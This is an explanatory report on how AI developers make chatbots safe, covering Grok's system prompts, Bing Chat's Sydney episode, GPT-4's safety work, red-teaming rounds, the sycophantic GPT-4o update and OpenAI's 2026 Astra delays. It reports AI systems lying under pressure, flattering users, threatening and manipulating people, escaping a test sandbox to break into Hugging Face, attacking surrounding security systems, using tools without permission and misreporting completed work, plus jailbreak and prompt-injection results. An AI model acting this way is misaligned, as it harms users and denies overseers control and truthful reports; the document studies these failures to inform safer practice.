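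The system prompt was less effective at preventing dishonesty. xAI called explicit instructions in the system prompt its "primary safeguard" against tendencies such as deception and political bias. It measured deception with MASK, a set of 1,000 questions that pressure a model to lie. An answer counts as a lie if it conflicts with the belief the model states when asked separately. Even with an instruction to be honest, Grok 4 lied on 43% of the questions. xAI states that the prompt sharply reduced deception but gives no baseline, so the size of the reduction is unknown.

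A refusal policy gives the model a fairly clear test to apply to each request. Honesty under pressure is harder to secure with an instruction because, in another case of competing objectives, something else in the MASK conversations pushes the model to lie.

### Testing Grok 4 without the prompt

SplxAI's *Grok 4 Without Guardrails* (2025), an outside test published five days after the model's release, made the missing comparison. SplxAI ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios with no system prompt, with a basic one for a finance chatbot, and with a version that its own tool had strengthened. The company had a commercial interest in the result because it sells that tool, which rewrites system prompts to make them more resistant to attack. Higher scores are better.

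| | No system prompt | Basic prompt | Strengthened prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, safety | 0.42% | 98.81% | 100% |
| Grok 4, security | 0.30% | 90.74% | 93.60% |
| GPT-4o, safety | 18.04% | Not reported | Not reported |
| GPT-4o, security | 33.78% | Not reported | Not reported |

The difference between no prompt and a basic prompt is probably too large for the vendor's interest to explain fully. An informal test on the forum LessWrong, *xAI’s Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails*, also got harmful answers from Grok 4 without a sophisticated jailbreak. Together, the two results support xAI's claim that its prompt mattered a great deal and Bicking's suspicion that Grok 4 had few safeguards besides the prompt.

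The scores near 100% deserve more caution. A prompt that restricts a chatbot to finance can make it refuse a request for bomb-making instructions because the request is off topic, and SplxAI reports no over-refusal rate. Its tool also rewrites the prompt after each failure and retests it on the same attacks, so the last column partly measures how well the prompt fits those attacks. GPT-4o scored only 18% on safety without a system prompt, so trained refusals alone were not enough in this test either.

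### How xAI moved refusals into training

xAI's later reports describe more safety training with each generation. For xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), published in November, the company trained the model on examples of good replies to harmless and harmful requests. It also trained the model to be honest, and introduced a new input filter. The filter missed 3% of direct requests for restricted biological knowledge and none of those about chemistry, but 20% and 12% when the requests came with an attack on the filter.

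Grok 4 had its refusal policy in its prompt, but xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April, describes training the newer model on that policy. xAI fine-tuned Grok 4.20 on examples of reasoning about the policy, much as OpenAI does in deliberative alignment, and then used reinforcement learning on harmful and harmless requests. In some areas it also used methods similar to safe completions.

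xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) and xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), from July and August, describe a layered system of training, prompts and filters. Training now teaches the model to refuse, while the prompt mainly steers it towards honesty and away from refusing harmless requests, with extra attention to weapons.

The table gives the main results. The Grok 4.1 results are for the version that reasons before answering, and the Grok 4.20 results are for the single-agent version. AgentHarm measures how often a model uses software tools to carry out malicious tasks, such as fraud. AgentDojo measures how often an attacker can hijack the model by planting instructions in material it reads during a task.

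| Model | Harmful requests answered | With jailbreaks | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | Dishonesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 0% (English only) | 0–1% | 14% | 2% | 43% |
| Grok 4.1 | 7% | 2% | 14% | 5% | 49% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0% | 1% | 30% | 33% | 27% |
| Grok 4.5 | 1.1% | 0.73% | Not reported | Not reported | 0.67% (regraded) |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.93% | 0.04% | Not reported | Not reported | 1.90% (regraded) |

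The rise from 0% to 7% between the first two models may come from the added languages. Grok 4.1 oddly answered fewer harmful requests with a jailbreak than without one, but the jailbreak test was meant to count only requests the model would otherwise have refused.

xAI states that honesty training reduced lying in Grok 4.1, yet the model lied slightly more often than Grok 4 had with its prompt, and its sycophancy rate rose from 7% to 19%. Grok 4.20 had a much lower dishonesty rate, which xAI thinks may be due to better instruction-following. We can't conclude much from the apparent drop to 0.67% in Grok 4.5, because xAI had stopped counting answers as lies when the model was obviously playing a role.

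Grok 4.20 did worse on agent tests even as its harmful answers in chat fell almost to zero. It carried out 30% of the malicious tasks in AgentHarm, about twice as many as Grok 4, and attackers hijacked it in a third of the AgentDojo tests, up from 2%. xAI does not explain the increase. The model's refusals in chat evidently did not carry over to harmful tasks with tools. The reports for Grok 4.5 and 4.6 leave out both tests, so they don't show whether xAI solved the problem.

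Grok 4.6 did better than Grok 4.5 on xAI's standard set of jailbreaks but worse on StrongREJECT, a public set, where it answered 3.9% of harmful requests, compared with 1.5% for Grok 4.5. In xAI's hacking test, Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9% of the harmful or borderline requests and refused no harmless ones.

### Why a prompt works and who controls it

A system prompt depends on the model having learned to follow instructions in post-training. A reasoning model can also compare a request with a written policy before it answers. Abdulkadir's safety instructions did not reduce harmful answers from Mistral-7B-Instruct, a much weaker model. A good prompt can therefore replace many written refusals, but only in a model that has already had a lot of other training.

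A model that follows system prompts more closely is also easier to misuse. xAI's automated audit of Grok 4.20 found violations in 14% of ordinary chat tests and 18% of ordinary agent tests. With a system prompt that encouraged misuse, the violation rate was 32%, compared with 16% for Grok 4 and 20% for Grok 4.1. xAI describes this higher rate as a side effect of better obedience to system prompts. InstructGPT had shown the same pattern when told to be toxic.

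Whoever writes the system prompt controls the safeguards in it. Businesses that use Grok through xAI's developer interface can write their own system prompts, and a company that forgets to include a safety policy has only the protection of training and any filters. *Don't Change My View* (2025) cites Grok as an example of how little effort a provider needs to steer a model with a system prompt.

xAI had weak control over changes to Grok's system prompt. In February 2025 an instruction appeared that suppressed claims that Musk spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said in a post that Willison preserved that an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation. In May another unauthorised edit led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A faulty software update was enough to cause the July incident. Retraining a model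 takes more time and people than editing a prompt, which makes this sort of accident less likely, though a bad training run can be harder to undo.

After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts so that outsiders could see what the company had told the model. This helps only if the model receives the same text that xAI publishes, and the published prompts did not include the instructions behind the July posts.

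## What did Bing Chat show about releasing a lightly trained model?

In February 2023 Microsoft opened a limited preview of a chatbot inside its search engine, Bing. The chatbot ran on a model from OpenAI, which had released ChatGPT about ten weeks earlier. At the preview's launch, Microsoft described the model as more powerful than ChatGPT and customised for search. Within days, users posted conversations in which the chatbot insulted them, threatened them or declared its love for them. Many called it Sydney, Microsoft's internal codename for it.

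People often cite the episode as an example of what happens when a company releases a powerful model with too little training. The evidence for this is fairly good, though it is weaker for the more specific claim that Microsoft left out RLHF altogether.

### What users saw

The best-known conversation was with Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times. The chatbot tried to persuade him to leave his marriage and run away with it. GeekWire reports that the exchange unsettled him so much that he couldn't sleep. Other users got into arguments with the chatbot or watched it plan ways around its restrictions. In *Why is Bing so reckless?*, Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of current AI, also mentions blackmail and advice on committing crimes. He notes that ChatGPT tended not to do such things unless somebody used a jailbreak.

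Only some users provoked the chatbot on purpose. Another reported that its replies became distrustful after a harmless question about ASCII art.

Microsoft may have missed an early warning. Mikhail Parakhin, an executive on the Bing team, wrote on Twitter that Sydney had run for a year in several markets, mostly India and Indonesia, without any complaints of this kind. But according to ZDNET's *Microsoft: This is how we integrated ChatGPT-style tech into Bing search*, users in India had called Sydney "rude" in November 2022, and their descriptions almost exactly matched what users saw after the launch.

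### Limits on long conversations

About a week after the launch, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* gave the company's first account of the problem. Microsoft reported that 71% of users had given the AI-generated answers a thumbs up, but that in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive or respond in a tone the company had not intended. It said this happened because long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes mirrored the user's tone. It added that this took a lot of prompting and that most people would never see it.

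Parakhin explained that in a long exchange, the model could lose track of who had said what. It might then continue the pattern of the conversation, so that an argument led to more argument, or predict what the user would say next instead of replying. A base model behaves in much the same way, since it continues a text without taking the role of one particular speaker.

In a later post, Microsoft announced a limit of five exchanges per session and 50 per day. At the end of each session, the user had to clear the conversation and start again. Such a low limit was practical because the vast majority of users found their answers within five exchanges, and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

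The cap was a light guardrail that took Microsoft days to introduce. It stopped every conversation, including harmless ones, well before the length at which Microsoft had seen trouble. After a backlash on social media, Microsoft raised the limits to 6 exchanges per session and 60 per day, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. By March 25 the limits were 20 and 200, according to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023). By then, Microsoft had also added a counter for exchanges and a choice of three tones, from "Precise" to "Creative".

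By mid-March, GeekWire reported that Microsoft had quelled Bing Chat's tendency to argue with users. Microsoft had changed several things in those weeks, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the cap.

Microsoft's testing had also missed the drift in long conversations. Parakhin wrote that the team had discovered it only recently, because most people stopped after one to three exchanges. In Microsoft's *Building the New Bing*, Jordi Ribas, the vice president in charge of search and AI, wrote that the team had learned more from two weeks of real users than from several months in the lab. This is an argument for limited previews, but it also suggests that the lab tests included too few long or hostile conversations, which testers could have held without involving the public.

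### What Microsoft confirmed

When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, Microsoft confirmed that Bing had been using it. In *Confirmed*, Yusuf Mehdi wrote that users of the preview had already had "an early look" at the power of OpenAI's latest model, which Microsoft had customised for search. Fortune (2023) quotes a different wording of the announcement, which said they had used "an early version of this powerful model".

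The second wording is more informative, because it suggests that Bing's model differed from the GPT-4 that OpenAI released. But an "early version" could be a copy from partway through pretraining, a fully pretrained model with little post-training, or a model that had been through most of OpenAI's post-training and lacked only the last improvements. Ribas says OpenAI first shared the model in the summer of 2022, but he does not say whether Bing launched with that copy or a later one.

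OpenAI's publications don't settle the matter either. OpenAI says it fine-tuned the released GPT-4 with RLHF, but it withheld further details of the training method, citing competition and safety.

### The argument that Microsoft skipped RLHF

Less than two weeks after the launch, Willison highlighted a theory by Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI. Branwen suspected that Bing ran on an advanced OpenAI model that had not been through the RLHF used for ChatGPT. He guessed that OpenAI would not have given Microsoft the user feedback and paid annotations it had collected over years, so Microsoft would have relied instead on supervised training with sample dialogues, and a filter.

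He based part of his case on Microsoft's short schedule. ChatGPT's success had turned the Bing project into a race with Google, and Microsoft had little more than two months to respond. A team with a fixed deadline would probably choose supervised training, which is much easier to set up than RLHF.

He also pointed to how often the chatbot repeated the same sentence pattern with small variations, and how it got worse as conversations went on. Base models repeat themselves in this way, but models trained with RLHF seldom do, presumably because raters dislike it. If a model trained only by imitation writes one slightly odd reply, the next reply has to continue a conversation unlike those in its training data, and the mistakes can build up. RLHF can penalise this drift, although it would help most if raters had also scored long conversations.

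Finally, Branwen cited Microsoft's description of its safety work. At the launch event, Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's responsible-AI engineering team, said the company was working with OpenAI to improve the model through fine-tuning, but she did not mention RLHF. Her team had the model play a hostile user in thousands of simulated conversations with Bing. The model then labelled these conversations using guidelines adapted from those of expert linguists, and the team used the labels to look for gaps in its safeguards.

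This description helps explain why Microsoft's filter could stop obvious violations but miss the strange conduct. Bird's example was a request for help planning a school attack, a danger that a developer can anticipate and train a classifier to recognise. A declaration of love to a married columnist breaks no rule about weapons or crime, and each message in the conversation might look acceptable by itself. To catch it, a filter would need a category for manipulative behaviour towards the user and would have to analyse the whole conversation.

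However, Bird's account is weak evidence that Microsoft used no RLHF, because "fine-tuning" can include RLHF, as it does in OpenAI's report on GPT-4. Microsoft also stated in its launch announcement that the new model took "key learnings and advancements" from ChatGPT, though that phrase is too vague to be strong evidence of RLHF. On March 1 Parakhin wrote that the new tone settings involved "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models". Branwen read this as a hint that Microsoft had only just started using RLHF, but it is equally consistent with Microsoft having used RLHF from the start.

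Branwen later wrote that events had confirmed his theory. Microsoft's announcement confirmed the part about the model being a form of GPT-4. He relied on a report about a warning from OpenAI for his claim that the model lacked RLHF.

### OpenAI's warning

In June 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had urged Microsoft to move more slowly. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*, the warning concerned releasing a chatbot built on GPT-4 without further training. OpenAI reportedly cautioned that reducing inaccurate and bizarre responses would take time, but Microsoft went ahead. TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)* gives a similar account, but both articles rely on the Journal's anonymous sources, so neither independently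 confirms it.

If the report is right, the model's supplier thought before the launch that the model needed more training and predicted the kind of failure that followed. That is the best evidence that Bing Chat was undertrained. But the warning did not specify which training was missing, and it would fit either a model with no RLHF or one with a short or early round of it.

Marcus also suggested that Microsoft may have tried to reuse the RLHF component from an older model and found that it did not work on the new one. Reinforcement learning can be sensitive to small changes. Marcus gave the example of a system that set records at Atari games, then broke down when somebody moved the paddle by a few pixels. If he is right, a developer would have to repeat RLHF for each new model, and ChatGPT's good behaviour would not have guaranteed the same from Bing.

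He was adding to four possibilities from Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton. Narayanan suggested that Microsoft might have released the new model without safeguards, found its filter too annoying for a search engine, switched the filter off during the preview to learn what could go wrong, or relied on the prompt in place of the filter. Bird's account makes it unlikely that Microsoft released the model with no safeguards at all, since the company had clearly built some.

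### Search results, long chats and the prompt

Comparing Bing Chat with ChatGPT is natural because both came from OpenAI's models, but the two products differed in more than their training.

| | ChatGPT in early 2023 | Bing Chat at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-3.5 | An early version of GPT-4 |
| Post-training | Included RLHF | Included fine-tuning; RLHF uncertain |
| Web search | None | Added search results to the prompt |
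| Instructions | Short | Apparently long, with rules about secrecy |

Web content could directly influence how Bing Chat behaved. During a conversation, a component called Bing Orchestrator wrote search queries and passed the results to the model. After Sydney's outbursts had spread through newspapers and social media, asking about Sydney could fill the prompt with examples of it behaving badly. The model might then continue in the same character.

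This probably made some conversations worse, but it can't have started the problem if users in India saw the same rudeness in November, before any such coverage. Microsoft also doesn't seem to have considered search results the main cause, because in the same post that described the trouble with long sessions, it planned to quadruple the search data it sent to the model for factual questions.

The complaints from India also pose a problem for Branwen's theory. Parakhin said Sydney developed gradually from an older Microsoft model, and it is unclear which model the Indian users were talking to. If it was the older one, a lack of RLHF on GPT-4 cannot explain their experience. A likelier cause would be something Microsoft carried over between versions, such as the prompt or its dialogue data.

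People suspected that the prompt had made the chatbot hostile because users got it to print what looked like its instructions, which included keeping its rules confidential and resisting manipulation. Such instructions might have made it hostile to anyone who questioned it. But the printed text is unreliable, because it mentioned abilities that the chatbot is unlikely to have had, and Parakhin pointed out that the real prompt would have included example conversations.

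Conversation length explains when Bing Chat misbehaved better than it explains why the misbehaviour included threats. As a chat goes on, the model's own earlier replies make up more of the text it has to continue, so a small lapse in tone can grow. But people also had long conversations with ChatGPT, and it rarely threatened them.

None of these explanations rules out light training as a contributing cause. A hostile user, an alarming search result or a badly worded rule can make a chatbot misbehave, and training affects how easily it recovers. Grok's posts in July 2025 probably also came from both a trigger and weak training, since xAI blamed an instruction to match other people's tone and critics blamed weak safety training. Microsoft reported that Bing's model mirrored users' tone, but didn't mention any instruction to do so.

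A proper test would run two copies of the model, one with RLHF and one without, on the same conversations, prompt and search results. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI has published such a test. The closest substitute is OpenAI's published comparison of two versions of GPT-4.

### GPT-4 before and after its safety work

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* compares "GPT-4-early", which OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions, with "GPT-4-launch", which was trained further to be helpful and harmless. GPT-4-early shows how the model behaved with minimal safety measures. OpenAI chose it over the base model because outside experts found the base model hard to use in their tests.

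In OpenAI's examples, GPT-4-early suggested where to buy unlicensed guns, wrote comments urging people to join al-Qaeda and described how to launder money without detection. GPT-4-launch refused all three requests, but it complied when a user asked it to reword an antisemitic statement to get past Twitter's moderators. OpenAI picked these examples by hand, so they show what kinds of answers changed but not how often.

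The system card's headline figures seem to fill that gap, but most of them measure GPT-4-launch against a different model.

| Result for the released GPT-4 | Compared with |
|---|---|
| Responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often | GPT-3.5 |
| Followed OpenAI's policy on sensitive requests, such as medical advice, 29% more often | GPT-3.5 |
| Produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, down from 6.48% | GPT-3.5 |
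| Answered about 60% of questions correctly on a test of truthfulness, up from 30% | An earlier version of GPT-4 |

GPT-3.5 was an older and less capable model that had already been through RLHF. The 82% figure therefore combines the effects of a new base model and a new round of safety work. It does not measure how much safer GPT-4 became between its early version and its release, let alone how much RLHF contributed. The figure is also relative, so a drop from 100 to 18 forbidden requests answered out of 1,000 would give the same percentage as a drop from 500 to 90.

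OpenAI's automated safety tests covered categories such as hate speech, self-harm advice and help with crimes. A chatbot could do well on all of them and still pester a user to leave his wife. So even much better scores would not show that the extra training had fixed Sydney's faults.

Nobody has confirmed that Bing ran GPT-4-early or anything close to it. OpenAI's examples of GPT-4-early's failures are mostly harmful answers to harmful requests. They do not resemble Sydney's unprompted hostility, although OpenAI may not have looked for that in long conversations. If GPT-4-early was polite to its testers, whatever Microsoft added or changed would deserve more of the blame.

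The early version also refused harmless requests and hedged too much. To correct this, OpenAI had its models rewrite forbidden requests into harmless ones that were as similar as possible, then trained GPT-4 to answer them. Simply adding more refusals would have been faster, but it would have made the chatbot more irritating to use.

### Six months or eight?

OpenAI states on its product page that it spent six months making GPT-4 safer and more aligned. The system card gives the same figure for "safety research, risk assessment, and iteration". Some accounts of the release give eight months because they count from an earlier date. GPT-4 finished its initial training in August 2022, when OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to attack it, and came out on March 14, 2023, a little over seven months later. According to a footnote in the system card, some safety work began even earlier, with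 tests of unfinished versions of the model. Six months is therefore a reasonable figure for the main effort, as is eight if those early tests are included.

Either figure includes much more than training. OpenAI also used the time to test successive versions, build classifiers for monitoring, and plan the release. It was still testing the launch version with attacks on March 10, four days before releasing it to the public. The Alignment Research Center, an outside group, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help, but never had access to the final version.

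OpenAI said it took so long to release GPT-4 partly because it feared a race between AI companies. Forecasters it consulted predicted that waiting another six months would slow such a race. By the time OpenAI published this, Bing's users had been talking to an early version of GPT-4 for five weeks.

Those five weeks are short compared with the six months or more that OpenAI spent on the model. Bing would have had most of the benefit of that work if it launched with OpenAI's latest version, but if it launched with the copy from the previous summer, it would have had almost none and would have relied on Microsoft's own training. Neither company has ever disclosed which is closer to the truth.

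## Does more tuning and testing before release make a chatbot safer?

Bing Chat's problems suggest that companies should spend more time on a chatbot before releasing it, but that could mean training the model on more safety data, running more rounds in which testers attack the model and developers repair it, or allowing more days before the launch. A company can do more of one without doing more of the others. A run of reinforcement learning on Meta's largest Llama 2 model took less than two days of computing, while testing and repair went on for months. Testing makes a chatbot safer only if the company then retrains the model, adds a guardrail or holds back the release.

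### How much safety data a model needs

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* varied the amount of safety data and kept the rest of the training the same. The researchers started with 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke a chatbot. GPT-3.5 Turbo turned these into instructions and wrote safe replies, mostly refusals. The researchers then added 100 to 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 ordinary ones and trained a separate copy of the model on each mixture.

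A LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, trained without safety examples, gave unsafe replies to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Adding 100 safety examples, or 0.5% of the training mixture, lowered its average harm score, but the substantial drop came with 500 to 1,000 examples, or about 2% to 5%. A larger LLaMA model and a Falcon model followed a similar pattern. Another model assigned the harm scores, on a scale from 0 to 4, so they don't show what share of requests the models refused.

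When its training data included 2,000 safety examples, the model gave over-cautious replies to more than half of 50 harmless questions with alarming wording, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" Ordinary ability tests did not reveal this problem. On BoolQ, a reading test, the model scored 77.16 without safety data and 77.09 with 2,000 examples.

Touvron and colleagues ran a much larger experiment of the same kind. They trained six versions of Llama 2 on the same ordinary data, plus 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of Meta's safety data.

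| | *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* | Touvron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 20,000 | About 900,000 |
| Safety examples | 0 to 2,000 | 0 to about 100,000 |
| Largest share of safety data | 9% | 10% |
| Main measure of safety | A model that rates harm | Meta's safety reward model |

Average safety scores rose considerably as safety data grew, while average helpfulness scores stayed about the same. False refusals became more common but remained rare on ordinary prompts. Both scores came from Meta's own reward models, and the one for safety missed many unsafe replies.

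Touvron and colleagues plotted the full range of safety scores and found that the lowest ones, which mark the worst replies, disappeared only gradually as they added safety data. A small amount of this data can therefore make a chatbot usually refuse plainly harmful requests, but a developer who stops there will leave more of the rare, very bad answers.

### Rare, disguised and multi-turn requests

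The form of the safety examples can matter as much as their number. "How do I break into a house?" and "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house" ask for the same thing. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, models trained on safety examples phrased as questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on examples phrased as instructions. A mixture of the two forms worked well. Rewriting some existing examples in another form might therefore help more than adding a thousand of the same form.

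Neither experiment shows how much data a model needs to resist jailbreaks. The smaller one included no jailbreak tests, and its researchers expected skilled attackers to find jailbreaks that worked. Other results suggest that more of the same data helps very little. Lyu and colleagues found that training Llama-2-7B-Chat on extra plain refusals hardly protected it, while training it on examples of recovering from a harmful opening did protect it. Kim and colleagues also gained little from adding harmful prompts to supervised training.

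Chatbots are also harder to keep safe in long conversations. Of the roughly 2,000 adversarial prompts in Meta's human evaluation, 623 had several turns, and the models tended to break the safety guidelines more often on these. Falcon's short replies helped it on single prompts, but it did much worse on longer conversations. Touvron and colleagues think Falcon's supervised training lacked multi-turn examples. The evaluation compared finished models, so we can't use it to work out how many long conversations the training data should include.

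Easy tests can stop showing improvement while harder ones still reveal many failures. On ToxiGen, an automatic test of hateful text, the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 model produced toxic output 21.19% of the time before post-training and 0.02% afterwards. The tuned model still broke Meta's guidelines on 4.45% of adversarial prompts written by people, but a team using only ToxiGen would have seen no reason to keep working on safety.

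### What rounds of attack and repair add

Testers can attack a model to find out which examples its training data lacks, so developers don't have to guess. Each round of Meta's testing supplied training data for weaknesses that the current model had. By the end, people found successful attacks on the smallest Llama 2-Chat model only a quarter as often as at first.

Meta also retried the prompts that had worked in earlier rounds. On average, each new candidate model resisted 90% of them. That is a large improvement for one round, but about a tenth of the known failures remained. These are probably harder to fix than the average failure, so the next round may fix a smaller share.

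The testers also described changes that these rates don't capture. Early versions gave harmful answers without noting any problem. Slightly later versions said the content was inappropriate but supplied it anyway. Touvron and colleagues report that the latest versions no longer did this. A program that counts refusal phrases might have scored the intermediate versions as much safer, when they had mostly learned to add a disclaimer.

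A falling discovery rate is good evidence of progress against the testers, but weaker evidence of progress against new attackers, who may try things the testers did not think of. The UK AI Security Institute kept finding new universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, even though OpenAI worked to block each one the institute reported. More rounds of testing and fixing make an attacker's work slower and more expensive, but they may never make the model secure.

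### Months for GPT-4, days for o3

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had drastically shortened its safety testing. GPT-4 was tested for six months, but testers had only days to evaluate o3, a new reasoning model, according to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. People involved said that testing had become less thorough and had too few resources, and they blamed pressure to keep up with competitors. The newspaper's sources were eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025).

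Comparing OpenAI's six months for GPT-4 with the few days for o3 exaggerates how much testing time fell. The six months included safety research and repeated changes to the model, while the few days were the time testers had to examine o3, and some of its safety training must have taken place before then. Still, the accounts of eight people with direct knowledge of the process are a good reason to think that testing did become more hurried.

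OpenAI had promised to train special versions of its models to find out how much they could help with dangerous tasks, such as making biological weapons. Such tests can reveal knowledge that an ordinary chatbot withholds, but they require custom data and outside experts. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had run these tests only on older, less capable models.

The other complaint concerned checkpoints, copies of a model saved partway through development. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff called it bad practice to test a checkpoint and then release a later version. Such a test will miss any fault introduced in the last stage of training. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the released models. The Alignment Research Center had not seen the final version of GPT-4 either.

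Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, partly because automation had made testing more efficient. Around the same time, OpenAI revised the framework it uses to assess dangerous abilities. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes a plan to combine deeper reviews with automated tests that can keep up with frequent updates. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as the adjustment did not increase overall risk.

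Automated testing is a reasonable way to find rare faults of a known kind. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one of every 100,000 conversations. In 10,000 test conversations, the chance of seeing this at all is only about 10% (1 − 0.99999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰). Raising the chance to 95% takes about 300,000 conversations, which software can run in days but human testers can't. A fault this rare still matters in a popular product. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT in spring 2025. If each had one conversation a week, the fault would appear about 5,000 times a week.

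This calculation holds only if the test conversations resemble real ones and the grader recognises the fault. A grader that hasn't been told to look for a fault can miss it in every one of 300,000 conversations. Two weeks after the Financial Times report, OpenAI released an update with a fault of this kind.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began to roll out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had recognized a problem, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

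OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to several changes involving user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and newer training data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

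A modest change in reward weights can have this effect. In a hypothetical example, a flattering reply scores one point lower than an honest one on the main signal and two points higher on user feedback. If the main signal makes up 80% of the reward and user feedback 20%, the flattering reply scores 0.4 points lower overall. At 60% and 40%, it scores 0.2 points higher, and training starts to favour it.

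OpenAI had not skipped its tests. It ran several kinds, and most of the results were encouraging.

| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new version |
| Safety tests, mostly about malicious users | No test for sycophancy |
| Hands-on testing by OpenAI's experts | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off |

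The experts did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The update had good test results, but a few people had a bad feeling about it. OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

Running the same trial for longer might not have helped, and could have made OpenAI even more confident in the update. The trial measured whether users liked the replies, and rewarding the model for replies that users liked was probably part of what made it sycophantic. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot. Testing the model on conversations about serious personal decisions might also have exposed the fault, and OpenAI admitted that it had not paid much attention to how many people used ChatGPT for such advice.

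After the update, OpenAI added sycophancy to its release tests and planned trials with volunteers who would give direct feedback. It also promised that problems such as deception or a bad personality could block a release, even if the only evidence was an expert's impression and the metrics looked good.

### Astra's delay in 2026

The reasons for delay were more serious by the summer of 2026. In July, two OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, which was not involved in the break-in, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's risk framework. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. The company says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks and did not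 restart its largest training run until August 28.

OpenAI used part of this time to protect itself from its own models by isolating their code more strictly, restricting their network access and removing shared services that might have security flaws. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) also describes a new monitoring system. Classifiers check the model's activations at every token and pass suspicious activity to automated investigators, which are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

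OpenAI also strengthened Astra's refusals, tested the whole system with new attacks, and rechecked the jailbreaks it had already fixed. To see whether Astra would cheat, OpenAI gave it very hard or impossible hacking tasks in a simulated environment, where it could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Both models ran without the public product's safeguards.

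The delay can't explain all of this large difference. OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to several long-running projects, including changes to pretraining and more careful grading during reinforcement learning. Some of these must have started well before the summer. OpenAI also based the test on the Hugging Face break-in, so the result is better evidence that OpenAI fixed a known problem than that Astra would behave well in an unfamiliar situation.

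### GPT-6.1 Astra fails its tests

OpenAI planned to release an improved model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026 but cancelled it in late September. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told CBS News (*OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*) that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on how it described its work to users. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the model would also use outside tools and services without asking permission.

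GPT-6.1 Astra was worse in these respects than GPT-6 Astra, which had come out less than a month before. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Jain said the newer model was not always honest about what it had and had not done. So a later version of a model can be less safe than an earlier one, even at a company that has just strengthened its safeguards.

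Jain's explanation suggests how this can happen. OpenAI also wants to avoid "laziness", giving up as soon as a task becomes difficult, and GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. But a model that tries harder to get past obstacles may also get past deliberate ones, such as a request for permission. A developer who tests only whether the model completes its tasks would see this as progress.

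Testing clearly helped with GPT-6.1 Astra by keeping it from the public, though it did not make the model safer. With the GPT-4o update, by contrast, OpenAI went ahead despite its experts' doubts. The evidence against Astra was stronger, because it did worse than its predecessor on tests designed for these problems. OpenAI plans to investigate the cause and use the same base model for further reinforcement learning that rewards the right behaviour. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the cancellation as part of the normal course of business.

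### Reviews at each stage

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) set out a more general procedure, which divides a model's development into three stages and requires the model to pass a safety review before moving to the next.

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | OpenAI's staff, for practical work | More reliance on the model's own behaviour and on controls around it |
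| Release | People and organisations outside OpenAI | The same, with wider access |

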